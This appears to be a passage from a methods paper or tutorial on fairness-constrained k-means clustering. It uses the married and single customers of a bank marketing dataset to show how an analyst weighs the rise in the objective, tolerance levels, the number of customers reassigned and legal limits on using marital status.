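The 40,004 married and single bank customers of Mantuano and colleagues show how an analyst can put these considerations together.

The analyst should first run unconstrained k-means and count the married and single customers in each cluster to find the group gap. With two clusters, the balance is almost at its maximum, so the gap is at most about 0.03, and moving about 400 customers would close it. With ten clusters, the balance is far lower, but it describes only the worst cluster, so the analyst needs the full table of counts to find the gap.

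The next step is to estimate the floor, on a random sample if the data are large. If the floor is well above the unconstrained objective, no algorithm can achieve perfect fairness without a large increase in the objective, and the analyst can skip the remaining steps unless a looser target is acceptable. The bank data show no sign of such a floor, since the objective under the fairness constraint was still falling at fifteen clusters.

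Running two good methods, such as MPFC and the method of Kim and colleagues, from many starting points helps separate the effect of the constraint from the weaknesses of an algorithm. If the two methods reach different objective values, the lower one gives a better estimate of how much the constraint raises the objective.

The analyst can then plot the k-means objective against the target balance. For this bank with ten clusters, relaxing the tolerance from 1% to 10% reduces the increase in the objective by only 2 percentage points. A tolerance of 30% reduces it by 7 points, but allows a cluster with 25% single customers, compared with 32% overall.

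Using more clusters can also offset the loss in quality. The unconstrained clustering into ten has an objective of about 827, so the almost perfectly fair clustering into fifteen, at 810, is slightly tighter. A bank that can handle fifteen segments instead of ten can meet the proportions almost exactly without losing compactness. This doesn't work when the floor is high, as in SYNTHETIC-B, the artificial dataset with separate groups, where even five fair clusters have a higher objective than two unconstrained ones.

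The analyst should count how many people the constraint moves to a different cluster. If the gap with ten clusters were 0.2, at least 2,558 customers would have to move, about 6% of the total. The analyst should also compare each group's average distance to the centre before and after, because the overall increase in the objective can hide a loss that falls on one group.

Finally, the analyst needs to check how the clusters will be used. The bank data come from telephone marketing, where the cluster might decide who gets which call. A customer loses little by being farther from a centre, so a hard constraint with fifteen clusters and a 10% tolerance is a reasonable choice. If several clusters lead to the same call, only their combined group shares matter, and a constraint on the combined shares would raise the objective less. A trial on a few thousand customers would show whether sales suffer,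 which the k-means objective doesn't measure. If the calls offered loans in the United States, the bank would need legal advice first, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by marital status and the constraint uses it to assign customers. If the bank were instead clustering home addresses to place ten branches, it should drop the proportion constraint and compare how far each group has to travel.
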